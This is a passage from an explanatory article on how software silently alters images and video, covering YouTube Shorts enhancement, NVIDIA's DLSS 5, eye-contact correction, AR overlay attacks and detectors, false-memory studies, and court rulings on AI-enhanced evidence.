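Mr. Bravo's videos illustrate another problem with the comparison. Inside a camera, noise is an error, so removing it brings the picture closer to the scene. In a finished video, grain may be part of the work, and software that has only the pixels to work from can hardly distinguish grain added by an artist from noise produced by a cheap sensor. The phone comparison works best for people who upload clips straight from their phones and have never thought about the texture, and Shorts presumably has many such users.

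YouTube could have made a better argument: that the enhancement only undoes the blur caused by its own compression, so viewers see something closer to what the creator approved. YouTube has the uploaded files, so it could test this by measuring whether the enhanced copy or an ordinary compressed copy is closer to the upload. Reports of warped ears and lost VHS grain suggest that at least some enhanced videos were further from the upload than ordinary compressed copies would have been.

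### "No GenAI"

YouTube also argued in its defence that the method was not generative AI. Samuel Woolley, who studies disinformation at the University of Pittsburgh, told the BBC that the phrase "machine learning" was an attempt to obscure the use of AI. He is right that machine learning is a branch of AI, but Ritchie had specifically denied using generative AI.

The denial depends on a narrow definition of generative AI. According to Tubefilter, Ritchie wrote that the term "typically refers to technologies like transformers and large language models". A network can fall outside that definition and still invent detail. Real-ESRGAN, a public upscaling network, is neither a transformer nor a language model, yet Samsung's researchers used it to produce examples of hallucinated detail.

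The Atlantic suggested that YouTube's method might resemble generative AI, since diffusion models also turn noisy images into clear ones. It said this similarity could explain why the altered Shorts looked AI-generated. This is weak evidence, because cameras removed noise long before diffusion models existed, and ordinary noise removal followed by sharpening can produce much the same look.

Suppose that the skin on a cheek varies by two brightness levels from pixel to pixel, and that at the jawline the brightness drops from 150 to 110. Noise removal that flattens small differences erases the texture of the skin but leaves the jawline. A standard sharpening formula then exaggerates whatever differences remain:

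$$\text{output} = y + k\,(y - \bar{y})$$

Here $y$ is the brightness of a pixel, $\bar{y}$ is a weighted average of that pixel and its neighbours, and $k$ is the strength. If the average is 140 just inside the jawline and 120 just outside it, then with $k = 1$ the inner pixel rises to 160 and the outer one falls to 100. The drop in brightness at the jaw has grown from 40 levels to 60, and the skin beside it now has no texture. Flat areas with hard outlines look a lot like the "oil paint" and "plastic" that viewers described.

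This formula can't change the shape of an ear, though. If the warping was real and not a side effect of compression, it suggests the use of a network that redraws shapes, which may or may not be generative.

An enhancement's effect on the content of a picture matters more than the name of the method, which is a poor guide to what changed. Creators can now test for this effect by uploading two copies of a close-up that shows a faint scar, one with the enhancement box checked and one without. If the scar is missing only from the enhanced copy, YouTube's software has removed a feature of the person's face. If both copies look alike, the test is inconclusive, because YouTube doesn't enhance every video.

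The method was also irrelevant to Shull's concern, which was his reputation. He feared that viewers would think he used AI to make his videos or that somebody had deepfaked him. Someone scrolling through Shorts judges a clip by how it looks and is unlikely to have read Ritchie's post on X.

### Older series and television sets

Streaming services have upscaled old programmes with AI. Netflix's "HD remasters" of classic sitcoms such as *A Different World* caused outrage, and TechRadar describes warped faces and uncanny backgrounds in them. The "HD" label indicates that the picture has more pixels but not where they came from. A remaster can be a new scan of the original film, which may hold detail that the broadcast never showed, whereas AI upscaling of an old video copy cannot recover that detail. Streaming viewers also have less choice than YouTube's. TechRadar notes that they have little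 control over what a service shows them, so someone who wants to see the actors' unaltered faces may have to find an old disc or recording.

A television's owner can usually turn down sharpening or noise removal in the picture settings, but can't turn off upscaling, because a 4K panel has to fill all its pixels whatever the source. A video can also be enlarged more than once. If YouTube enlarges a 480p video to 1080p and the television enlarges the result to 4K, the screen shows about twenty pixels for each one in the upload. The owner may know from the advertising that the set upscales. The video's creator can refuse YouTube's enlargement but has no control over the television's.

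### DLSS 5 and characters' faces

Video games rely on upscaling more than any other kind of picture. In 2018, the graphics chip maker NVIDIA introduced DLSS, which lets a game calculate fewer pixels and uses a neural network to estimate the rest. NVIDIA says that with version 4.5, AI generates 23 of every 24 pixels on the screen. That figure fits a game that calculates one frame in six and a quarter of the pixels in that frame, or $\tfrac{1}{6} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{24}$ of all pixels.

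DLSS 5 also changes how the scene looks. NVIDIA announced it in March 2026 and released it on 3 September with the basketball game *NBA 2K27*. DLSS 5 uses the colours of a frame and data on how each part of the image is moving to recognise skin, hair and light sources, and to generate lighting and surface detail that the game could not calculate in time, such as the glow of light through an ear. TechRepublic's *Nvidia DLSS 5 Backlash* contrasts this with earlier versions, which mostly refined what was already on the screen. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described DLSS 5 as blending "hand-crafted rendering with generative AI", using a term that YouTube avoided.

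Complaints began with the first demonstration of DLSS 5. PC Gamer's *DLSS 5 clearly overwrites game characters with AI beauty standards* reports that Grace Ashcroft, a character in *Resident Evil Requiem*, appeared with fuller lips and sharper cheekbones. The writer watched the video several times to see whether different lighting could explain the change, and still saw a substantially altered face.

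NVIDIA maintains that DLSS 5 leaves characters' facial geometry as the artists designed it, which may be true but doesn't answer the complaint. DLSS 5 runs after the game has turned its three-dimensional model into pixels, so it can't change the model. But players see only the pixels, and a darker shadow under a cheekbone makes the cheekbone look sharper. NVIDIA also stresses that the same frame always produces the same result. This keeps a face from changing at random between frames, but it wouldn't stop a network from consistently giving every woman fuller lips.

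Developers can control the effect of DLSS 5. They can choose among three models, adjust the strength, and mask characters so that the software enhances only the background, according to TechSpot. The studio behind *NBA 2K27* used masking to fine-tune the players, whose faces come from scans of real athletes. These controls could prevent what happened to Grace Ashcroft, if the character's designers get to use them. Capcom, which makes *Resident Evil*, seems to have known nothing about the demonstration, according to Creative Bloq's *Even major developers were shocked by Nvidia's DLSS 5 announcement*. But NVIDIA's announcement quotes a Capcom executive praising DLSS 5, so perhaps the management knew and the developers didn't. A week before its release, DLSS 5 leaked through an update to *NBA 2K27*, as Video Games Chronicle's *Nvidia’s controversial DLSS 5 officially launches this week via NBA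 2K27* reports, and people began using it in other games, presumably without settings from those games' artists.

Players of *NBA 2K27* have to install a new driver and turn on "DLSS Neural Rendering" in the video settings, so the change is hardly silent for them. Inven Global's *Innovation or AI Slop?* reports that they can switch it on and off during play by pressing F9, which lets them see both versions of a face within a second. They can't adjust the strength, which NVIDIA leaves to developers. Someone who watches a recording of the game online can't switch the effect off and may take the altered face for the one the artists made.

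## Live alteration in video calls, headsets and glasses

In a video call or a headset, software changes a view while people are responding to it. An overlay is computer-made content added to a live view of the world, such as an arrow on the pavement that shows the way to a station. Engineers call it diminished reality when software removes real things from the view, for example by erasing a parked van so that the wearer can see the shopfront behind it.

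### Adding light and rebuilding the view

Augmented-reality glasses have clear lenses, so the wearer sees the real world directly, and a small display adds light on top. In simplified form, the light that reaches the eye from any direction is

$$L_{\text{eye}} = t\,L_{\text{world}} + L_{\text{display}}, \qquad L_{\text{display}} \ge 0,$$

where $t$ is the share of light that the lens lets through. The display can only add light, so nothing in the view can get darker than $t\,L_{\text{world}}$. Glasses can put a white arrow on a dark road but not a black arrow on snow, and they can't remove a lit lamp, although they can hide it behind something brighter. Some glasses can also darken their lenses. But a lens is too close to the eye to be in focus, so a dark patch on it has blurred edges and can't neatly cover an object.

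A headset that covers the eyes has no such limit, because it shows the room only through camera images (passthrough). The software can blend virtual content into those images using a mask, as a face filter does with retouched skin. Where the mask is 1, the virtual pixel replaces the camera pixel, whether that was light or dark. To remove the van, the software also has to fill the hole it leaves. It can reconstruct the shopfront if the cameras saw it from another angle a moment earlier, but otherwise it has to invent one.

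Consumer devices do much less than this. Meta's Ray-Ban Display glasses, on sale since 2025, show messages and directions on a small screen in one lens, which a wearer would be unlikely to mistake for part of the street. heise online's *Researchers warn of visual attacks in Augmented Reality* describes how Meta's Quest 3 headset films the surroundings and blends in digital content. Apple's Vision Pro also shows the room through cameras, and the wearer can turn a dial to replace it with a landscape. In video calls, it sends a computer-made likeness of the wearer's face because the headset covers the real one.

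The wearer chooses these replacements. Without being asked, the headsets mainly change the geometry of the room as they redraw it for each eye. Researchers have shown that passthrough headsets can mislead people, using misleading content they built themselves. The idea that glasses will secretly alter a wearer's view of the street for an advertiser or a government is a forecast.

### Why a live view is harder to check

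Video calls and headsets normally leave no file, so users who doubt what they saw may have nothing to examine afterwards, whereas they can save a photograph, ask for the original and examine both later.

People looking at the same thing may also see different versions of it. Two headset wearers could read different words on the same door, each assuming the other sees the same words. In a video call, the sender's device can change a face before transmitting it, and the sender may never see the altered version.

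Users also have little time to react. A headset wearer may decide within a second whether to step forward, and an interviewer begins judging a candidate while the candidate is still talking. Small visual faults can affect such judgments. Nature Asia's *Glitchy video calls break down more than just conversation* (2025) summarises research in which interrupted connections affected hiring, parole decisions and trust in medical advice. Those faults were accidental and the research wasn't about altered faces, but they affected parole decisions even though the quality of someone's connection is irrelevant to their fitness for parole.

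A headset wearer does have one good check, which is to take the headset off. The person watching a caller's face has no equivalent.

### Eye-contact correction

People in a video call look at the face on the screen instead of the camera above it, so they seem to be looking down. If the other person's eyes appear 7 centimetres below the camera and the phone is 35 centimetres from the caller, the caller's gaze is off by about 11 degrees.

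In July 2019, Apple added a setting called FaceTime Attention Correction to a test version of iOS 13 (Fortune, 2019). MacRumors' *Testing the New FaceTime Attention Correction Feature in iOS 13* (2019) reported that the setting seemed to use a depth map of the face from the front camera to adjust where the eyes pointed. Users exposed the alteration by holding the arm of a pair of glasses across their eyes, because the software warped the straight arm when it moved the pixels around the eyes.

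Apple later called the feature Eye Contact. Wccftech's *Enable / Disable Eye Contact Feature in FaceTime for iPhone* quotes the company as saying that it uses machine learning to "subtly adjust the position of your eyes and face". According to iDownloadBlog's *How to disable FaceTime eye contact correction on iPhone*, it is on by default on iPhones, and owners can turn it off in the FaceTime settings. In September 2020, AppleInsider told readers that if they had made a FaceTime video call since upgrading to iOS 14, they had already used it. AppleInsider thought the effect was so subtle that hardly anyone would have bothered to switch it on. Because it was on by default, a feature that few people would seek out altered the eyes of a great many callers. The person who sees the altered eyes cannot turn the feature off, because the setting belongs to the caller whose eyes change.

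If the caller was looking at the other person's face on the screen, the adjusted eyes give a truer impression of the caller's attention than the camera's view did, but they give a false one if the caller was reading an email just below that face.

Microsoft offers a similar effect for Windows computers in two strengths. The standard version subtly corrects the gaze of someone looking down from the camera to the screen. Microsoft notes that it doesn't adjust left or right movement, so a glance at a second monitor still shows. The "teleprompter" version corrects more aggressively, for people whose eyes move all around the screen as they read. Microsoft's *When to use Windows Studio Effects* recommends it for "presenting or reading from notes". If a job candidate used it, the interviewer would lose a useful sign that the candidate was reading out prepared answers.

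Windows users have to turn on the eye contact effect, so it isn't silent for them. But according to Microsoft's *What is Windows Studio Effects?*, effects typically apply in most apps that use the camera once they are on. Someone who turns on eye contact for a presentation may forget it's still on during a job interview days later.

### Replaced advertising boards

Sports broadcasters have been replacing parts of live scenes for years. Since the 2022–23 season, North America's National Hockey League has covered the advertisements on its rink boards with digital ones in television broadcasts. Spectators in the arena see the physical boards, while viewers in different places can see different advertisers during the same play.

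The technique relies on the boards being flat, fixed and known in advance. Software uses each camera's position, direction and zoom to calculate where the boards fall in the frame. It then identifies the pixels that belong to players in front of the boards and draws the new advertisement on the rest of the boards. If it mistakes a player's pixels for the boards, part of a stick or a skate vanishes into the advertisement. Viewers complained about these glitches in the first season, and about moving advertisements that distracted them from the game.

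This combines diminished reality with an overlay, and it reaches a mass audience without a notice on every shot. The stakes are low because few viewers rely on a broadcast to learn what is painted on the boards. The alteration is also fairly easy to check, since thousands of people in the arena can see the real boards and the broadcaster could keep the untouched camera feed. A headset wearer looking at a shop sign might have nobody else to confirm what it says. The headset would also have to find a sign it had never seen before while the wearer's head moved, which is a harder technical problem, so good results on a hockey rink don't imply good results on a street.

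### Altered smiles on video dates

The strongest evidence that an unnoticed live change can affect how people feel about each other comes from a speed-dating experiment, *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction* (Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 31 single heterosexual people (15 men and 16 women, average age 22). Each was due to have four unscripted four-minute video dates, but one woman didn't turn up, which left 60 dates in all.

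Software tracked each face and deformed the mouth and other features to make the person smile slightly more or slightly less. It applied the same shift throughout the date. In a quarter of the dates it increased both smiles, in a quarter it decreased both, and in the other half it increased one and decreased the other. Participants saw only their partner's altered video, never their own. Before each date they rated a photograph of the partner on seven-point scales, and afterwards they answered the same questions about the date.

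People thought that their partner liked them more when the software had increased the partner's smile. But they themselves most wanted to see the partner again when the software had increased both smiles, and significantly more than after either kind of mismatched date. The differences were medium-sized, at more than 0.55 standard deviations. People also found conversations better when the two changes matched, even when the software had reduced both smiles.

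Nobody could see the change to their own face, so the effect of matched smiles must have reached them through the partner, who did see it and presumably behaved a little differently. Arias-Sarah and colleagues found one such difference in men's voices. When the woman's smile was increased, the resonances that help give the man's voice its character shifted upwards. They found no sign that people copied the artificial smiles with their own faces.

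The researchers asked participants increasingly specific questions to find out whether anyone had noticed the changes. They began with the quality of the picture and sound, and ended by explaining that software had changed the smiles in some people's dates and asking participants whether they thought this had happened in theirs. They concluded from the answers and from transcripts of the dates that nobody had consciously noticed. Consistent with this, participants didn't rate the increased smiles as significantly smilier than the decreased ones.

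The experiment was small, with only about 15 dates for each of the four combinations. Every date involved a change, so without unaltered conversations for comparison, the results can't show whether matching bigger smiles raised attraction above its normal level or mismatched ones lowered it. The simplest prediction, that people would be more attracted to a partner with an increased smile, got only borderline support. The participants were also strangers, and a friend who knows someone's usual smile might notice a change sooner.

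The participants had given written consent but learned the study's purpose only afterwards, under a procedure that an ethics board had approved. The researchers then told everyone that the faces had been subtly altered, and that this might explain any discomfort during the dates. They describe covert control over how other people perceive each other as the "most dystopic scenario" for such filters. Their experiment tested this scenario by having a third party change both people's faces without either of them knowing.

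No replication seems to have appeared. Arias-Sarah's *Always up to date CV* listed none in early 2025. Other laboratories could attempt one using the team's shared video-call software, which *DuckSoup* (Arias-Sarah, 2023) describes as free and open-source. *Smiles tweaked by AI can boost attraction, a speed-dating study shows* (Science News) reported plans to study changes of gender, gaze and age, and their effect in settings such as job interviews.

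In *Let the Avatar Brighten Your Smile*, an older experiment, pairs of people talked through avatars, and some saw their partner's smile enhanced. They noticed more smiling, rating it 6.43 against 5.24 for normal smiles, but found the avatar's movements no less realistic. So people may notice a stronger smile and still attribute it to the other person.

### When viewers can tell that a face is processed

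Retouching can also harm the person it is meant to flatter. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026) showed 2,000 people in the United States short clips of speakers who were lying or telling the truth about someone they knew. Some clips were unaltered, some had been run through Microsoft Teams with skin smoothing, lighting adjustment and a virtual background, and the rest showed a cartoon-like avatar in place of the speaker. Each participant watched six clips, half of them lies, and could double their pay by judging at least five correctly.

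When all six clips had the same treatment, smoothing and a virtual background made no significant difference to trust, and avatars lowered it slightly. When the treatments were mixed, the average trust rating on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.50 for unaltered speakers, 0.48 for retouched ones and 0.42 for avatars. The loss for retouching is real but tiny, about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale participants used.

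This seems to conflict with the finding by Gulati and colleagues that a beauty filter makes strangers look more trustworthy. That may be because their filtered photographs looked like ordinary ones, while a virtual background often has visible flaws around the hair and shoulders. Navajas Fernández and colleagues always used the background together with the smoothing, so it's unclear from their experiment whether viewers reacted to the background or the smoothing.

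Participants were no worse at detecting lies in altered clips, and no more likely to suspect the speaker of lying. The researchers take this as evidence against the fear that such tools make lies harder to spot. That evidence is limited, because people are poor at detecting lies even when the face is unaltered, which leaves little accuracy for an alteration to reduce. In earlier research, people were right 54% of the time on average. In this experiment, 289 of the 2,000 participants earned the bonus, compared with about 219 who would have earned it by tossing a coin. The clips were also recordings, so participants could not ask the speaker a question and watch the reaction.

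### How people react to false overlays

Some alterations in headsets work only because the wearer doesn't notice them. In redirected walking, for example, a virtual-reality system slowly rotates the scene so that wearers curve away from a wall while thinking they are walking straight. This lets them explore a large virtual space in a small room. Tseng, Khamis and colleagues (2022), in *The Dark Side of Perceptual Manipulations in Virtual Reality*, point out that a user can agree to redirected walking in general and still be unable to tell when it is happening or what it is for.

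Tseng and colleagues warn that someone could misuse such techniques to cause injuries. Their evidence comes from two workshops and two demonstration programs. In the workshops, eight researchers and designers imagined harmful uses, assuming technology 10 to 20 years ahead. This produced forecasts and did not measure what users would notice. The programs show that misuse is technically possible.

*Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2023) measured how 21 people wearing a passthrough headset responded to altered views. In one task, participants watched a real monitor and clicked when a red box turned green. At one point the headset placed a virtual green box over the real one, which was still red, and 15 of the 21 clicked. Nobody had clicked too early in the round without overlays. The virtual box was unconvincing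 because the researchers had deliberately misaligned it and left it partly transparent. One participant said they kept clicking because "it should work".

The false boxes also slowed people down when no overlay was present. About 6% of clicks were unusually slow in the comparison round, but once overlays began appearing at intervals, 39% of the clicks made between them were unusually slow. Some participants had evidently stopped trusting the real box too.

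Another task tested whether an overlay could keep people from noticing something real. Participants counted virtual playing cards while a message on a monitor behind the cards asked them to raise a hand. The message grew larger and began to flash, yet 13 of the 21 participants responded only after the cards had gone. The researchers had told most participants to stay aware of their surroundings. The cards removed nothing from the view, so software may not need diminished reality to keep a wearer from noticing something.

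Of the 20 participants whose interviews survived, 14 at first took the unexpected content for a glitch, and some thought it was there to help them. Two tried to swat the green box away with their hands. Ten guessed it might be a deliberate part of the study, and two worked out the study's full purpose, but the overlays had affected them too. People may therefore notice that something is wrong without knowing that someone has altered their view, and those who do work it out may do so too late for it to help.

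The participants were mostly young people with a technical background, and the researchers don't claim that their numbers apply more widely. The study compared false overlays with no overlays, so a helpful overlay might also have slowed people down. *Is It Real?* (2026) adds that the tasks were simple tests, unlike the situations where people would use a headset. A driver who has used the same junction for years might be harder to fool than someone watching coloured boxes, or might react even faster out of habit.

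*Mind Games! Exploring the Impact of Dark Patterns in Mixed Reality Scenarios* (Meinhardt, Demharter and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of manipulative design in mixed reality. Hiding information affected users in much the same way as manipulating their emotions and senses, which suggests that hiding things deserves as much attention as distorting them.

### Detecting misleading overlays

If wearers can't reliably spot a false overlay, software might do it for them. Most recent attempts use vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about pictures. *ViDDAR* (Xiu, Scargill and Gorlatova, 2025) presents a system that checks for two problems. Virtual content can block the view of a real object, as when an overlay covers a stop sign, or it can make real information hard to interpret correctly, as when an overlay appears to change the number on a speed limit sign.

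ViDDAR is a "full-reference" system, meaning it compares the view with the overlay to the view without it. This is a great advantage over examining only the finished picture, because a covered stop sign leaves no trace in the altered view but is plainly visible in the camera image. *Toward Safe, Trustworthy and Realistic Augmented Reality User Experience* (Xiu, 2025) describes a second detector, VIM-Sense, and lists attacks that combine several senses among the unsolved problems. In Cheng's study, seven of the 20 participants at first mistook a sound from the headset for a real one, which suggests why such attacks matter.

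Xiu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), from the same group at Duke University, collected 312 real-world videos, which ten people checked, and tested 11 commercial and open models on them in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality*. The models understood contradictory virtual content reasonably well but had room for improvement, and it was hard to make them both accurate and fast. Newer models are probably more accurate. Speed may remain the bigger obstacle, because someone walking at a normal pace covers about 1.4 metres in a second and may already have passed the kerb if a warning comes a second late.

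These detectors check for overlays that contradict the surroundings or get in the way of a task, and a slightly bigger smile does neither. Comparing the displayed image with the camera image would reveal the change, but in a video call the camera image stays on the sender's device, and in a headset the maker's software controls access to it. A full-reference detector can therefore protect a wearer from a malicious app if the headset's maker cooperates, but it offers much less protection when the maker's own default changes the view.

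## When an altered picture is relied on as a record

A record here means a picture that someone uses to settle what was there. Police use photographs to establish who stood where, landlords to decide who pays for a stain, and doctors to check whether a mole has grown. An overlay disappears when the wearer takes the headset off, but a photograph or scan can stay on file for years, and someone may later use it for a purpose nobody foresaw when it was made.

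A change that is harmless in a keepsake can be serious if the picture is later used as a record. Suppose a phone smooths a man's skin in a holiday portrait and erases a faint scratch on his cheek. His family won't mind, but if he later says that somebody scratched him that afternoon, the portrait seems to be evidence against him. The phone processed the picture before anyone knew it would be used as evidence.

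People who edit their own photographs know that they did so. *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026), a study of people editing personal photographs with generative AI, points out that the people they share the pictures with may not know. When a camera makes the change by default, even the photographer may not know. Forensic examiners may also miss it. Masud and colleagues explain that examiners have traditionally trusted images straight from the camera and looked for signs of later tampering. Detail that the camera invented is in the file from the start, so a search for later edits may find nothing wrong.

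### How often people notice an alteration

The best-known measurements of how well people spot altered photographs are from before generative editing. For *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017) showed 707 people ten photographs each, half of them altered by hand, and asked whether each one had been changed. People were right 66% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They recognised 60% of the altered photographs and wrongly suspected 28% of the untouched ones. In a second experiment with 659 people and new photographs, accuracy was 62%.

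People did better with physically impossible changes, such as shadows that implied two suns, than with plausible ones. The plausible changes included airbrushing (whitening teeth and removing spots, wrinkles or sweat), which is the part of the study closest to default beautification.

Researchers often summarise such results with a measure called d-prime:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of altered pictures that people call altered, $F$ is the share of untouched pictures that they call altered, and $z$ converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who can't tell the difference scores 0. Someone who scores 2 and favours neither answer is right 84% of the time. Nightingale's participants scored 0.80 and 0.56.

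AI editing doesn't seem to have made altered pictures easier to spot. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), 153 people judged single images with no time limit. They recognised 63.8% of ordinary AI edits, in which the software had also slightly changed the rest of the picture. Restoring the original pixels everywhere outside the edited area lowered recognition to 56.2% and d-prime from 0.92 to 0.73. Participants also mistook 28.4% of the real photographs for edited ones.

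Deng (2026), in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, tracked the eyes of 59 people through their webcams while they judged AI-edited scenes. Some edits were plausible, such as replacing a dog with a cat, and others were implausible, such as replacing it with a toaster. Participants looked at the edited area in 81% of the trials with an edit, but judged only about 49% of those trials correctly. The size of an edit mainly affected whether people looked at it, while its plausibility affected whether they recognised it as an edit. Webcam tracking is imprecise, but the result fits the earlier finding about airbrushing. An invented letter on a number plate is small and plausible, so people may look at it without suspecting an edit.

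People may fail to spot an altered picture even when they can compare it with a real one. *CannyEdit* (2025), which presents an image-editing method, reports a test in which people saw an edited image beside a real one. General users picked out the edited image 49% of the time and experts 42%, where guessing would score 50%. The developers included only their successful edits, so this is close to a best case for the software. Experts also did poorly in a test of deliberate forgeries. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, 24 reviewers with PhD-level training were right 50.5% of the time about images of the kind scientists publish as results.

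None of these experiments tested a camera's own enhancement, which is probably harder to spot because it usually changes texture and fine detail without replacing objects. The participants also knew that some pictures might be fakes, whereas an insurance clerk looking at a photo of a dent has no such warning.

Even the rates from these experiments would make people poor inspectors. Suppose that one picture in a hundred contains an alteration that matters, and that staff perform like the participants in Nightingale's first experiment. Of all the pictures they flag, the share that really is altered is

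$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.60}{0.01 \times 0.60 + 0.99 \times 0.28} \approx 0.02.$$

About 46 of every 47 warnings would be false, and the staff would still miss four altered pictures in ten.

### Altered pictures and false memories

An altered picture can change a witness's memory of the event, so the memory may not be a reliable check on the picture. Psychologists knew this before AI editing. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the research, cites work by Nash and colleagues that found that doctored photographs had a small but consistent effect on people's beliefs about past events.

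Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, tested AI edits on 200 people in the United States. Everyone first looked at 24 unaltered pictures for two minutes in total, then played Pac-Man for two minutes. Four groups of 50 then each saw a different second set. One group saw the same pictures again, another saw them with 12 of the 24 edited by AI, the third saw short AI-generated videos of the original pictures, and the fourth saw videos of the edited ones. The edits changed the content of the pictures, for example by adding a military vehicle, removing melted ice or changing a woman's expression.

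Finally, participants answered questions about the original pictures. Of the 12 that mattered, the group that saw the originals twice got an average of 2.3 wrong. The group that saw edited stills got 3.8 wrong, or 1.67 times as many, and the group that saw videos of the edited pictures got 4.6 wrong, or 2.05 times as many. The video group was also more confident in its wrong answers than the first group was (5.4 against 4.5 on a seven-point scale).

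The study applies only partly to a phone's automatic changes. Smoothed skin or crisper leaves would give people little to misremember. Features such as Google's Auto Best Take are a closer match, because they can combine faces from different moments and so change somebody's expression. The experiment also tested people's memories only minutes after they had looked at strangers' photographs for about five seconds each. Someone who was at the event has other memories to draw on, although those fade over the years while the picture stays available.

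Every group saw a notice calling the second set enhanced, so the edits weren't silent. The notice didn't prevent the errors, but nobody can tell whether it reduced them, because no group saw the edits without it. "Enhanced" is also a poor warning because it suggests a better version of the same scene.

### The copiers that changed numbers

In 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel discovered that some Xerox copiers changed digits in the documents they scanned. On a building plan, three rooms with areas of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres all came out as 14.13. In a table of costs, some sixes had become eights.

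The cause was a compression method, not a neural network. To save space, the software cut each page into small patches, roughly one per character. When two patches looked similar enough, it stored one and printed it in both places. In a coarse scan, a 6 and an 8 may differ by only a few pixels, so the software sometimes substituted one for the other. The wrong digit looked as sharp as the right one would have, because it was copied from elsewhere on the page.

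Xerox first pointed to a notice in the machine's settings and recommended the higher-quality factory defaults. Kriesel then got wrong digits at those settings too, and Xerox acknowledged a software fault and issued a patch. By Kriesel's account, the fault had been in the machines for about eight years. It came to light because the plan labelled a large room as no bigger than a small one. A wrong digit in an invoice or a dosage table might have looked reasonable. Authorities in Germany and Switzerland later ruled out this kind of compression for archived documents.

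### Pinch-to-zoom in the Rittenhouse trial

In November 2021 a court in Kenosha, Wisconsin, tried Kyle Rittenhouse, who had shot three people, two of them fatally, during unrest the year before. Prosecutors wanted to enlarge a drone video on an iPad using pinch-to-zoom. Rittenhouse's lawyer objected that Apple's software used artificial intelligence to create an estimate of what was there. The judge told the prosecutors to show that it didn't, and gave them a short break to find an expert. They couldn't find one in time, and the jury watched the video on a large television without the zoom.

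The objection was probably wrong about the iPad. Ordinary zooming can blur an edge but can't produce a rifle that wasn't there. The objection would have fairly described the generative zoom that phones gained a few years later. The judge later admitted stills that a state crime laboratory specialist had enlarged with forensic software, after the defence questioned the specialist about the added pixels. The jury acquitted Rittenhouse.

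The lawyers noticed the zoom at once because somebody performed it in front of them, but the same video had already changed less visibly. The defence complained that it had received a 3.6-megabyte file, while the prosecution's copy was 11.2 megabytes. Software had apparently compressed the video when a prosecutor sent it. This removed detail and added none, but for a time the two sides were preparing their cases from different pictures without knowing it.

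### Why a court excluded enhanced video in State v. Puloka

The first known American ruling on AI-enhanced video came from a trial court in King County, Washington, in 2024. Prosecutors had charged Joshua Puloka with three murders after a fight at a bar. According to Quimbee's *State v. Puloka*, he claimed that he fired in self-defence and killed the victims unintentionally. A bystander had filmed ten seconds of the shooting on a phone, and the jury could already see that video, as Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* explains. The defence argued that the video was blurry and low-resolution, and wanted to add a version that its expert had enhanced with Topaz Labs software.

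Washington courts admit a new scientific method only if the relevant experts generally accept it, a standard known as the Frye test. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* reports that the judge, Leroy McCullough, took the relevant experts to be forensic video analysts, who had not accepted the Topaz software. That choice largely decided the matter, because film-makers use the software widely. They want convincing pictures, which training for realism produces.

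McCullough also objected that nobody could examine the method, which the ruling, as quoted by Gizmodo, describes as using "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". According to SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024), McCullough warned that the enhanced version would confuse the jury about what witnesses had described, and that arguing over how the software worked might become a "trial within a trial".

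Information theory supports the decision. Let $X$ be the scene, $Y$ the recording and $Z$ a version that software computes from the recording alone. Then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. No enhancement can therefore contain more information about a particular fight than the original video. The defence still had a reasonable point, because people don't extract everything a blurred video contains, and enhancement can make some of it easier to see. It can also make a guess look like an observation. Notebookcheck's *Washington judge rejects AI-enhanced video due to inaccurate image modifications* adds that the software removes details as well as creating them.

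The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the case was unusually clear because everyone knew which version was enhanced and the original was available. If the bystander's phone had applied a similar network before saving the video, the enhanced version would have been the only one, and probably nobody would have asked for a hearing.

### Proposed changes to US evidence rules

Under the federal rules, a photograph can be shown to a jury if a witness confirms that it's a fair and accurate picture of the scene. As Nightingale and colleagues point out, the photographer doesn't have to testify. An honest witness could therefore vouch for an altered picture, particularly if the altered detail was too small to see at the time.

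Federal rule-makers have spent three years on two proposals about AI. The first, Rule 707, covers evidence that is acknowledged to be AI output and resembles an expert's opinion but is offered without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) gives the example of a facial-recognition match presented by someone who merely "pressed the button". After mixed public comments on a 2025 draft, the committee decided in May 2026 not to proceed for now. It rewrote the draft to require the party offering such evidence to give notice and, ordinarily, to have an expert explain how the AI produced it reliably.

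An ordinary phone photograph would probably fall outside this rule, because a snapshot isn't usually an expert opinion. It is less clear whether the rule would cover a photograph offered as evidence of a number that only generative zoom made legible. A court might well treat a human analyst's reading of the same number from a smudge as expert opinion. But to argue that the photograph should be treated the same way, a lawyer would first have to know that the camera had done something similar.

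The second proposal, Rule 901(c), covers deepfakes, which a note by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2024) defines as audio or video items that AI has altered so that they are not what the party offering them says they are. The opponent would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is a deepfake. The party offering it would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. This is a sensible way to stop lawyers from calling every inconvenient video a deepfake, but it gives little help against silent alteration. An opponent who doesn't suspect the camera won't challenge the picture, and one who does suspect it may have no unaltered version to compare with the picture.

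The committee has drafted this rule but not approved it. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium planned for October 2026 on whether either rule is necessary. In the same month, OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could challenge the courts, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports. Change is unlikely soon. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts Rule 707 more than three years away at the earliest, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

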